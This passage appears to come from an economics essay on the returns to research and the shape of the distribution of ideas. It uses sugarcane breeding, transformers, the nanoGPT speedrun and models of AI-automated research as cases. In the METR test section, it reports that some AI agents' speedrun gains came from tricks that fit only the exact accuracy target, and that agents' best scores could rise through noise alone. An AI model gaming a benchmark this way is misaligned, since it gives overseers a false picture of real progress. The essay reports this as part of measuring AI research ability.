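We also cannot infer from a Pareto tail in the data alone that paradigms follow a Pareto distribution. *Inverse Problems under Sarmanov dependence structure* cites work by Jacobsen and colleagues showing that this inference needs further conditions. The power law might instead come from the ideas within each paradigm. Measuring the distribution of paradigms directly would be difficult, since most fields have had only a handful, which is too few to learn much about the tail.

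### Refining or exploring

How often to look for a new paradigm is an economic choice. In *Long Waves and Short Waves*, Jovanovic and Rob (1990) model it as a choice between seeking a major discovery and refining past ones. The model's only two parameters describe the beliefs that guide exploration and the cost of a new discovery relative to that of refining an old one.

The relative cost of a draw also matters in the two-pool example. After K draws from the old pool, another has a 1 in K chance of beating the frontier, and a success adds one unit on average. A draw from the new pool has a 1 in √K chance, and a success adds two units. The expected gain from the new pool is therefore 2√K times as large, which is 20 times after 100 draws and 2,000 times after a million. If a draw from the new pool costs 200 times as much, it becomes better value only after 10,000 draws from the old pool. Researchers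 who considered only the next draw would refine old ideas until then before switching, even if they had known about the better pool from the start.

In practice, nobody knows the scale of a pool before sampling it. A team that explores will waste some draws on pools worse than the old one, but it can abandon those quickly and stay with a good one. Patient funders therefore have a reason to explore earlier than the comparison of single draws suggests.

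This choice also affects long-run returns. If new paradigms take more effort to find as a field matures, while refinement remains easy, researchers may sample fewer paradigms per thousand draws. Long-run r would then fall even if the paradigms' scales followed an exact Pareto distribution.

### Does the distribution shift at all?

Jones argues that a shifting distribution may be unnecessary. Every past, present and future technology is a recipe with some productivity, and discovering more recipes does not change the distribution of their productivities. Jones suggests that people who ask about a shift are thinking of the fact that discoveries come in an order. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. His model allows for this, because an idea can become an ingredient of later recipes. He adds that a shifting distribution would be easy to include.

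The fixed distribution plausibly describes everything that could be invented. But in Jones's model, recipe qualities are independent, so recipes with semiconductors are no better on average than recipes without them. A major discovery therefore gives researchers more recipes to try but does not make a typical recipe better.

The sugarcane record is hard to reconcile with a fixed distribution. The Barbados station ran both of its breeding programmes in the 1930s, and the one with chosen parents needed far fewer seedlings per success, probably because its draws were better. Chosen crosses may always have been a better part of a fixed set of possible crosses, but breeders changed the distribution they drew from when they moved to that part, and r depends on that distribution.

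An earlier change in sugarcane breeding widened the distribution. Breeders originally propagated the cane from cuttings, which produced nearly identical plants, so testing more of them could achieve little. Then breeders learned how to make the cane flower and reproduce sexually. Evenson and Kislev describe an enormous increase in variance once breeders could cross plants. Later, breeders raised the average of the traits they wanted by choosing the parents.

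The second programme's later results also suggest that the simplest model is incomplete. The programme's first five successes took about 9,000 seedlings in total, and the next nine took about 24,000. If each success had to beat all earlier ones in a fixed pool, the expected number of successes from those 24,000 seedlings would be only ln(33,000/9,000), or 1.3. Either some of the successful varieties did not beat all earlier ones, perhaps because they suited different growing conditions, or the breeders' choice of parents kept improving.

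*The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) provides evidence from many more countries. *Recharge* is the paper's term for work that improves the pool plant breeders draw from, including collecting seeds from traditional varieties, combining them into promising parent plants and crossing related species. In the paper's model, recharge moves both the average and the upper tail of the search distribution to the right.

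International research centres did much of this work for developing countries. They employed less than 5 per cent of the agricultural scientists in the combined national and international systems, but 36 per cent of the modern varieties came from their crosses, and another 20 per cent had a parent from a centre. The paper examines national breeding programmes for wheat, rice, maize, beans and potatoes between 1965 and 1996. It relates the number of varieties each programme released to the logarithm of its breeding staff, and lets the effect of staff depend on how many international varieties the country had already released. In the main estimate for all five crops together, a given percentage increase in staff has twice the effect in a country that had already released about 25 international varieties as in a country that had released none.

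These results favour distributions that improve, as in Kortum's version with spillovers, but they are not decisive. The statistical model assumes the logarithmic relationship instead of testing it, and counts varieties without measuring how much better each one was. National breeders may also have found it easier to succeed in countries whose climate suited the international varieties.

A new paradigm can also take decades to spread. Zvi Griliches called hybrid maize the "invention of a method of invention", because breeders still had to develop varieties that grew well in each region. Farmers in Iowa had hybrid maize 20 years before farmers in Alabama and 70 years before those in West Africa. Data that combine many regions or products can therefore show smooth improvement even if each one moved to a new pool all at once.

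### The transformer as an example

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that soon replaced recurrent networks in most language research. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

The switch to transformers fits all four descriptions. Some existing techniques, such as better ways of preparing data, also worked in the new networks, so the transformer may have raised the value of many ideas by a similar factor. It made some experiments faster and therefore cheaper. It also gave researchers new design choices to tune, and the best of these may have become harder to find as the work went on. The new pool of ideas may also have contained a larger share of exceptional ones, which would have lowered the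 tail index and raised r permanently.

All four can produce a burst of progress when researchers adopt the new design, so annual figures for research spending and algorithmic efficiency would not be enough to distinguish them. Counts of experiments would show how much of the burst came from draws that needed fewer resources. Testing whether the tail had changed would require the results of individual experiments from before and after 2017, including failures, all measured in the same unit.

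## What patents and AI algorithms show about the tail

AI companies do not publish complete records of their experiments, so the most direct evidence on the tail comes from older fields, where economists have estimated how much individual inventions earned and counted how often later work cited them.

### What inventions earn

In *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (2000), F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. The top tenth of each set earned 48 to 93 per cent of its total returns. Henry Grabowski and John Vernon similarly found that the most successful tenth of new drugs earned about half of the returns.

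If returns had an exponential distribution starting at zero, the top tenth would earn only 33 per cent of the total, so actual returns are more unequal than that. But the share alone isn't enough to tell whether the distribution is Pareto or lognormal. The top tenth earns half the total under a Pareto distribution with a θ of 1.43, and also under a lognormal one in which the logarithm of returns has a standard deviation of 1.28. For a search without spillovers, the Pareto distribution gives an r of 0.70 at every K, while the lognormal gives 0.38 after 1,000 draws and 0.26 after a million.

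In *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel studied the most valuable inventions by asking the owners of German patents from 1977 what their patents were worth. They included only patents that the owners had kept in force for the full term. Of the several distributions they fitted to the answers, a lognormal fitted best.

Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen disagreed in *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (2007). They accepted that the distributions look lognormal overall but argued that the extreme values follow a heavier tail. They estimated θ at about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, which included Harvard's income from patent licences, and at 3 to 5 for patent citations. If r were 1/θ, it would be between 1 and 1.7 for the financial returns and between 0.2 and 0.33 for the citations.

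The same disagreement exists for scientific papers. In 1998 the physicist Sidney Redner examined citations to 783,339 papers published in 1981 and found that the most cited ones roughly followed a Pareto tail with θ = 2. When he later studied 110 years of the *Physical Review* journals, a lognormal fit the citations better.

### Why a lognormal can pass for a Pareto

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a Pareto tail is a straight line and a lognormal tail bends slightly downwards. If the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of one, the lognormal's local tail elasticity, which is the steepness of the curve, rises from 2.7 at the level that one idea in a hundred exceeds to 3.4 at the level that one in a thousand exceeds, an increase of only about a quarter.

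Silverberg and Verspagen used a standard method that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. The researcher chooses a cutoff, takes the logarithm of each larger observation's ratio to the cutoff, and divides one by the average of those logarithms. For Pareto data, the estimate should be close to θ wherever the cutoff is. For the lognormal above, it rises from about 2.1 when the cutoff keeps the top 10% of observations to 2.4 for the top 5% and 3.0 for the top 1%.

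In a survey of 500 patents, those three groups contain 50, 25 and 5 observations. The random errors of the estimates are about 14, 20 and 45 per cent, so a rise from 2.1 to 3.0 could not be distinguished from chance. A researcher with half a million papers could detect the bend easily, because even the top thousandth would contain 500 papers. Surveys of patent value are rarely large enough to show whether the bend exists, although financial value is closer than citations to what economists want to measure.

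### Value and technical quality

Even a precise tail index for financial returns would not give the r that a forecast needs. A drug's earnings depend on how well it works, but also on how many people have the disease, what insurers will pay and whether a competitor arrives first.

Suppose a drug's earnings equal its technical quality times the size of its market, and that quality and market size are independent. If market sizes have a Pareto tail with θ = 1 and technical quality has a thin tail, Breiman's lemma implies that earnings also have a Pareto tail with θ = 1. An economist who looked only at earnings would conclude that r is one, even though the r for technical quality was falling towards zero.

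Competition can exaggerate differences in quality too. If a slightly better product takes most of the market, earnings might rise with the fifth power of quality. A tail index of 4 for quality then becomes 0.8 for earnings, which raises the apparent r from 0.25 to 1.25. Citations are also distorted, because researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known.

The data also omit most failures, since few people patent an idea that does not work. This would not matter if the tail were exactly Pareto, because the draws above any cutoff would have the same index as the whole tail. If the tail is lognormal, an estimate based on successes applies only to the part of the tail they came from, and r will be lower further out.

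AI research offers a better measure of technical quality. Researchers can train a model with and without a change to the training method and measure how much computing power the change saves.

### Two changes behind most of a decade's gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several well-known innovations in language models. They removed them one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations cut the requirement by a factor of less than 1.5, and only a few approached or exceeded 2.

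The gains also overlapped. If the individual gains had multiplied, a modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the baseline recurrent network, but the measured figure was 7.9. In logarithms, the combined gain was about two thirds of the predicted one, so a model that assumes separate improvements multiply perfectly would overestimate r.

Two changes had effects that depended on scale. The first was the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power of a recurrent network to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. The second was a change in how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended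 too little data in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. At 2023 budgets, the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain.

The other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. In logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of this total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent.

These gains are even more concentrated than a Pareto distribution would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues varied five kinds of component, and the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and a technique called mixture of experts bring the total to eight changes. If the gains followed a Pareto distribution, their logarithms would follow an exponential one. The largest of eight exponential draws makes up about a third of their sum on average, and the chance that it makes up 72 per cent or more is about one in a thousand. The pattern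 looks more like the case where a few paradigms differ enormously and the refinements within each are modest.

But eight items is a very small sample, and the result depends on how one groups them. The transformer combined several ideas, and counting them separately would make the gains look more even. The list is also selective, because Gundlach and colleagues chose innovations that had proved important.

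The transformer poses a larger difficulty for the search model, which fixes an idea's quality when researchers draw it. The transformer became more valuable after its invention as companies trained larger models, even without any further ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that all use the same algorithm but are trained with more computing power each year. Their efficiency advantage over a recurrent network grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that measure the series shows no progress.

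The dependence on scale affects the search for ideas as well as the measurement. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, so they may drop one that looks mediocre there but would be the best of all in a very large model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms is only about twentyfold at small scale.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study, fitted equations to data from published models and estimated a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. It also tested whether the benefit of algorithms changes with scale in this way but, unlike the controlled experiments, found a negligible effect. Published models differ in many ways, so the controlled experiments are better at isolating a single change. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the figure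 of 352 comes from a long extrapolation.

The conclusion that a few changes dominate is more robust than the exact figure. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference in scaling between the two kinds of network is wrong by a quarter in either direction. They would also still account for 72 per cent of the total, in logarithms, if the 2024 estimate of 22,000 is right and many small innovations supplied the whole gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

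### The nanoGPT speedrun

The history of language models contains too few large innovations to show the shape of the tail. The nanoGPT speedrun provides many more data points. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone may submit faster code, and each new record usually builds on the previous record's code.

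Training took 45 minutes at the starting point in May 2024. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold improvement. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) described a 0.6-second gain that brought the record to 81.2 seconds. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, human contestants then reached 79.7 seconds, and an automated research system from the developer Recursive reached 77.5.

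Such a list can be used to test how thick the tail is. If the draws are independent and come from a Pareto distribution, the proportional gains do not shrink, and their logarithms average 1/θ throughout the contest. They do shrink if the tail is thin. With an exponential tail, for example, the tenth record raises the frontier by roughly 10 per cent and the fiftieth by about 2 per cent.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (KellerJordan, 2024) lists the early record times. Later times come from METR and from *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that set the 69th record. If we measure quality by speed, the average gains are as follows.

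| Records | Training time | Average rise in speed per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 45 to 7.2 minutes | 20% |
| 11 to 21 | 7.2 to 2.93 minutes | 9.4% |
| 21 to 68 | 3.00 to 1.61 minutes | 1.3% |
| 68 to 77 | 1.61 to 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |

(The third row starts at 3.00 minutes because the organisers changed the timing rules after the 21st record.)

The gains shrank: the first 20 were on average ten times as large as the next 56, a difference too large to be luck. If this were a single search without spillovers, a Pareto tail would need an r of 0.18 to match the first ten gains and 0.013 to match the last 56. An exponential tail would have produced average gains of roughly 27 per cent up to the 11th record, 7 per cent from there to the 21st and 2 per cent after that, which is closer to what happened.

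The decline was uneven, however. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. In January 2026, ClassicLarry cut another 5.6 seconds, mainly by giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring words (*New Record*, 2026). That was a gain of 4 to 6 per cent, several times the average for the period. The average gain did not fall between the 21st record and the 77th.

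### Why the test is weak

The contest differs from the simple model in ways that could produce shrinking gains with any tail. Most importantly, improvements accumulate, so a contestant needs only a change that makes the current program faster, not a whole program better than every earlier one. If the percentage gain from each change came from the same thin-tailed distribution, the gains would never shrink. Stable gains would therefore not have shown that the tail is Pareto. Gains may shrink only because contestants have already improved the easiest parts of the program.

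Many of the ideas also came from outside the contest. METR classified each record with help from an AI coding assistant and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. On a log scale, the first two categories account for about 86 per cent of the progress.

Contestants borrowed most heavily from existing work at the start. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The 12th record, which raised speed by 43 per cent, mainly involved switching to a newly released software library. The early gains therefore reflect years of earlier research that the contest does not count. Once contestants had used up the existing ideas, they had to find new ones themselves, so the gains would have shrunk even if the tail were Pareto.

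The gain from each record also depends on when contestants choose to submit. The fifth record combined several changes to the network, while some later ones contained a single small adjustment. If contestants had submitted the early changes one by one, there would have been more early records with smaller gains.

Hardware may also limit further gains. BestHub reports that Recursive's 2.2-second improvement closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap to the hardware limit. That implies a limit of about 67 seconds, or room for only about another 15 per cent in speed. The limit presumably assumes a particular amount of calculation. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an essay by Gundlach or one of his co-authors, suggests that efficiency might still improve by several orders of magnitude if contestants could make larger changes to the architecture. It also notes that some of the tricks work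 only at one model size.

The most important figure missing from the list is the number of draws. Contestants do not have to report failed experiments, though the student team behind the 81.2-second record mentions dozens. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a count for a related contest, in which competitors may change little besides the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network during training. Two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930.

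Even this does not determine r, because nobody knows how many runs it took people to set the human record. If it took 1,000, the 10,000 new runs multiplied cumulative research by 11, and r is below 0.01. If it took 100,000, the new runs increased cumulative research by only a tenth, and r is about 0.2.

Failures also matter because they can inform later ideas. *GitSwarm* (2026) describes 20 AI agents that worked together on a similar training task and recorded their results in a shared history. In the first 24 hours they added 1,258 research entries and labelled 56 per cent of them as negative results. Later entries cited 70 per cent of these negative results. This suggests that the agents chose new ideas in light of old ones, and so that the draws were not independent, although a citation doesn't prove that the failure was useful.

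The speedrun is therefore reasonable evidence that proportional gains shrank in one narrow contest, but weak evidence about the tail of ideas in AI research as a whole.

### Estimating r from growth rates

Most estimates of r avoid individual ideas altogether and simply divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish the number of tests, which is unusually close to a count of draws from the distribution of ideas. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time. Epoch AI reports their central estimate of r as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12.

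Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. Their median estimate of r was above one in all four fields, but not significantly so in any of them. Each estimate used a single average growth rate for efficiency and measured research effort by the number of publishing authors. Their median estimate for the whole American economy was only about 0.25.

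Later work has not narrowed the range much. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and judged that r was probably above one. Forethought's simulation, which Davidson co-wrote, used values from 0.4 to 3.6.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r using two measures of research effort. The first was the number of published papers, which gave central estimates above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide and overlapping intervals. The second combined OpenAI's spending on computing power with its number of staff from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing power grew at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and efficiency at 1.1. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, research effort grew at about 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth by that rate gives an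 r of 0.96.

The most recent estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, is exactly one. They assume that efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments each triple every year. They call the calibration that uses this figure very rough.

### How much the estimate depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient. The table shows what each implies for r if research effort triples every year.

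| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.10 |

The choice of efficiency estimate alone can put r well below or well above one. r also depends on how fast research effort is assumed to grow. With efficiency tripling each year, r is 1.58 if effort doubles annually and 0.92 if it grows 3.3-fold, the rate at which the total stock of AI chips has been growing.

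Economists also disagree about whose effort to count. Language models use ideas from computer vision and from universities, so the staff of a few AI companies did only part of the research behind them. Young companies start small, and their staff have grown faster than the wider research community, so counting only the companies tends to make r look lower. Counting every paper in related fields would include much work that never affected language models.

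OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this new input out of their estimate because they didn't know how much the companies spend on it. If it averaged 5 per cent of research spending, including it would lower r from 1 to roughly 0.7.

In Gundlach and colleagues' example of identical transformers trained with growing budgets, efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year relative to a recurrent network. If research effort tripled every year over the same period, the growth-rate method would give an r of 0.44, even though nobody had found a new idea. Some of the measured returns to research may therefore be returns to building larger models, and those returns would disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing.

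### Why a ratio of averages assumes a constant r

The growth-rate method has a flaw that better data would not fix. Taking logarithms of the standard research equation and looking at how each side changes over time gives

proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

If A grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero and the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β, which is r. Cunningham and colleagues note that the method is exact only in this case. They consider it a reasonable approximation for the past because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady, but do not expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate research.

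The derivation also treats λ and β as fixed. In a search with an exponential tail, the frontier doubles between the thousandth draw and the millionth, while r falls from 0.145 to 0.072. The ratio of average growth rates over that period, ln 2/ln 1,000 or 0.10, is a fair average of r but does not show that r halved.

The way researchers choose a unit of quality can hide the problem further. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing between a measure X, its logarithm and its exponential by asking which should eventually grow exponentially when research does. This is sensible for fitting the standard equation. But a change of unit can turn a thin tail into a Pareto one, so the procedure tends to select the unit in which r looks constant, and that may not be the right unit for forecasting self-accelerating research.

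Stockfish illustrates another way an average can mislead. In 2020 its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. The estimate of 0.83 covers the jump and the research before and after it. It may be a good guide to chess programming over a decade that includes one such change, but not to the returns from further refining either version of the program, which it would predict poorly.

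In principle, economists could split a long series into periods and estimate r for each, but current data are rarely good enough. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. A decline in r is harder to detect than the effect of research, and economists cannot detect it at all from the typical AI data set, which has only one average growth rate for efficiency.

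## What the tail implies when AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems take over all of the research while their stock of chips stays fixed. If doubling A doubles the number of ideas they can try in a year, the search model becomes a loop. The rule T(A) = 1/K gives the typical frontier for each number of draws, and the frontier sets how fast K grows:

dK/dt = c × A

where c is a constant. Whether progress speeds up then depends on the tail.

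### Three tails in the loop

A Pareto tail keeps r at 1/θ, so progress accelerates if θ is below one, stays exponential if θ equals one, and slows if θ is above one.

With an exponential tail, the feedback loop hardly matters. Suppose a team has made 1,000 draws and makes another 1,000 a year. At that constant rate, it reaches 11,000 draws after ten years and 101,000 after a hundred. If the rate instead starts at 1,000 a year and rises in proportion to the frontier A, which is ln K after K draws, the totals are about 13,600 and 159,000. K grows only slightly faster than linearly, and the frontier after a century is 12.0 instead of 11.5. The growth rate of A is c/K, where c is the constant ratio of the draw rate to A, so it falls from the first draw onwards.

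A lognormal tail can produce a temporary acceleration. In the table, the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of 3, and c is chosen so that K grows at 10 per cent a year at the tenth draw.

| Draws | Frontier, as a multiple of the median idea | r | Annual growth of K | Annual growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 1.71 | 10% | 17% |
| 99 | 1,060 | 1.13 | 23% | 26% |
| 283 | 3,230 | 1.00 | 24% | 24% |
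| 1,000 | 10,600 | 0.89 | 23% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 0.76 | 15% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 million | 0.61 | 3% | 2% |

r falls to one after about 283 draws, when the best idea is about 3,230 times as good as the median. That is also when K grows fastest. Its growth rate is c × A/K, and one per cent more draws raises A by r per cent, so A/K rises as long as r is above one.

A's growth rate peaks slightly earlier than K's because it equals r times K's growth rate. Just before its peak, K's growth rate barely changes while r keeps falling, so their product is already shrinking. In the example, A grows fastest about 14 years after the tenth draw, and K about four years after that.

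How long the acceleration lasts depends heavily on the distribution's spread. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 4, r stays above one until the frontier is 3.4 million times the median. One could not tell from an early estimate of r whether the acceleration would end after a thousandfold improvement or a millionfold one.

### More draws, better proposals and cheaper tests

This loop changes only the number of draws, while the tail of the distribution stays fixed. AI systems can also change the distribution by proposing better ideas, or reduce the compute each test needs so that the same chips can support more draws.

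The standard research equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the search model, extra draws cannot replace better ones if the weaker researchers' pool of ideas has a ceiling below the frontier.

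Better proposals can turn a loop that fades into one that accelerates. With a Pareto tail and θ = 2, extra draws alone give an r of 0.5, so the loop fades. But if doubling A doubles both the number of proposals and the chance that each one exceeds any given high level, each doubling makes a year's research equivalent to four times as many of the original draws. Progress is then exponential at θ = 2 and accelerates at any lower θ.

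AI systems can also predict which ideas are worth testing, which can raise the frontier but lower the returns to further testing. Suppose that, for the lognormal pool in the table, the predictions account for a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of quality. If the team tests only ideas whose predicted score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the typical tested idea is 43 times as good as the median of the pool. After 283 tests, the frontier is about 14 times as high as it would be with random testing. But r is 0.87 instead of 1, because the selected ideas vary less in quality, which leaves less for further tests to exploit.

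Some evidence suggests that this judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by humans and its Claude models. Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

The computing power needed for testing can stop the loop altogether. If every test needs the same amount, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests each year, and K grows linearly. Even with θ = 0.5, which gives an r of 2, the frontier grows only as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls. The loop works as assumed only if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed per test in inverse proportion to A.

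It is an open question whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software progress alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow this way. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these extrapolations.

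### What agents achieve for their money

Cunningham and Shetty's small example comes from *autoresearch*, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent tried about 700 changes to a program and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11 per cent. If the 700 attempts had been independent draws of whole programs, about seven would have set records. The agent kept more because each change only had to improve its current best program. The average successful change raised speed by about 0.6 per cent. These totals cannot be used to calculate r because they do not show whether the later gains were smaller than the earlier ones.

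In July 2026, METR published a test that does compare gains with spending. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as human researchers given the same money. The agent achieves more than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR expected this pattern because agents had shown it in earlier benchmarks.

The test used the nanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 24 hours of work each and had together improved the time by 9.8 per cent. METR combined this with estimates from a language model and estimated that each one per cent improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the 78th record.

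METR retested the agents' solutions and found no real improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, which raised speed by about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which raised it by about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the exact accuracy target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish.

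The human benchmark is very uncertain, and the horizons depend heavily on it. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300, but it falls to $120 if a one per cent improvement costs humans $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The gains themselves are small and do not depend on the benchmark.

The agents made many draws from a narrow part of the pool. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. Because the tests are noisy, the best score among 650 useless changes would typically be about three standard deviations above the true value by luck. A graph of an agent's best score so far can therefore rise even if the agent has found no real improvement, as happened with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

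For the better models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount of speed, at least into the thousands of dollars. An exponential tail would produce this pattern, but so would a Pareto tail with a very low r, because the two curves are almost identical when the total gain is only one or two per cent.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully. METR expects a better setup to cost less without raising the final speed much. The test also didn't include humans working with agents, a combination that might do much better than either alone. In another set of runs, which started from the 12th record, METR found signs that the models' training data included later solutions.

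### A constant cost and a changing r

METR's human data show how much r can change even when researchers find improvements at a constant rate. As contestants cut the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5, each one per cent gain took about the same labour. In the standard research equation, this implies that β is about zero, meaning that progress did not get harder as the program improved. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

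By the 19th record, contestants had put in roughly 330 hours. One per cent more effort meant 3.3 more hours and raised speed by about 0.2 per cent, so r was 0.2. By April 2026, the total was about 1,650 hours. One per cent more effort meant 16.5 more hours and raised speed by about one per cent, so r was one. This rise in r did not come from any improvement in the search, because an hour of work still produced the same percentage gain in speed but was a smaller share of the total.

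As with fresh pools, the measured r depends on which past research the economist includes. If the 1,650 hours built on another 15,000 hours of relevant earlier work, r in April 2026 would have been about 10. A forecaster would do better to use the research effort needed for a one per cent gain over the next few months than either figure for r.

### When r falls towards a limit

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's simulation for Forethought lets r fall as software improves. It sets a limit to how efficient AI software can become, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that fully automate AI research. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. The length of each doubling is the length of the one before it multiplied by

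2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how well research speeds up with more AI labour. With the median assumptions, p is 0.3, because AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work and also have to share computing power for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's median starting value of r is 1.2. They began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4 because better training also makes AI systems more capable. They then lowered it to 1.7 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before 2030. These adjustments are large, so the figure depends heavily on judgement. Their r also includes the effect of scarce experiments, so a value of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4 in the standard equation.

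The next table compares a falling r with a constant one. In both cases, r starts at 1.2 and software at first doubles every 11 days, eight times as fast as the three-month doubling that Davidson and Houlden assume for recent years. The limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings.

| Time since full automation | Doublings if r stays at 1.2 | Doublings if r falls towards the limit |
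|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 6 months | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| 9 months | 49 | 20.3 |
| 12 months | infinite after 11 months | 22.5 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same forecast for the first three months, but the forecasts then diverge quickly. With the falling r, progress accelerates only for the first six doublings, and the doubling time shrinks by 11 per cent before lengthening again. Almost all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. A steady r of one would produce 32 doublings in the year, more than an r that starts at 1.2 and falls.

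For r to fall in this way, the tail must be one where the chance that a draw beats the frontier is proportional to (1 − s)^19 in this example, where s is the share of the distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude, that software has already covered. Near the start, this is almost the same as a Pareto tail with θ = 0.83, but further on it thins out towards a hard ceiling. The straight-line fall in r is therefore a particular assumption about the pool of ideas, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

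Across their full range of assumptions, they estimate a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They don't model new paradigms or the possibility that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after AI takes over the research, so they expect their estimates to understate the chances of both very fast and very slow progress.

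### A threshold for today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one point separates Claude Opus 4.8 from its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Progress accelerates without any growth in chips or human researchers if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (rise in ECI per unit rise in ln A) > 1

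They use 6.5 for the last factor, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r to one, so research effort would have to rise by about 15 per cent for each point.

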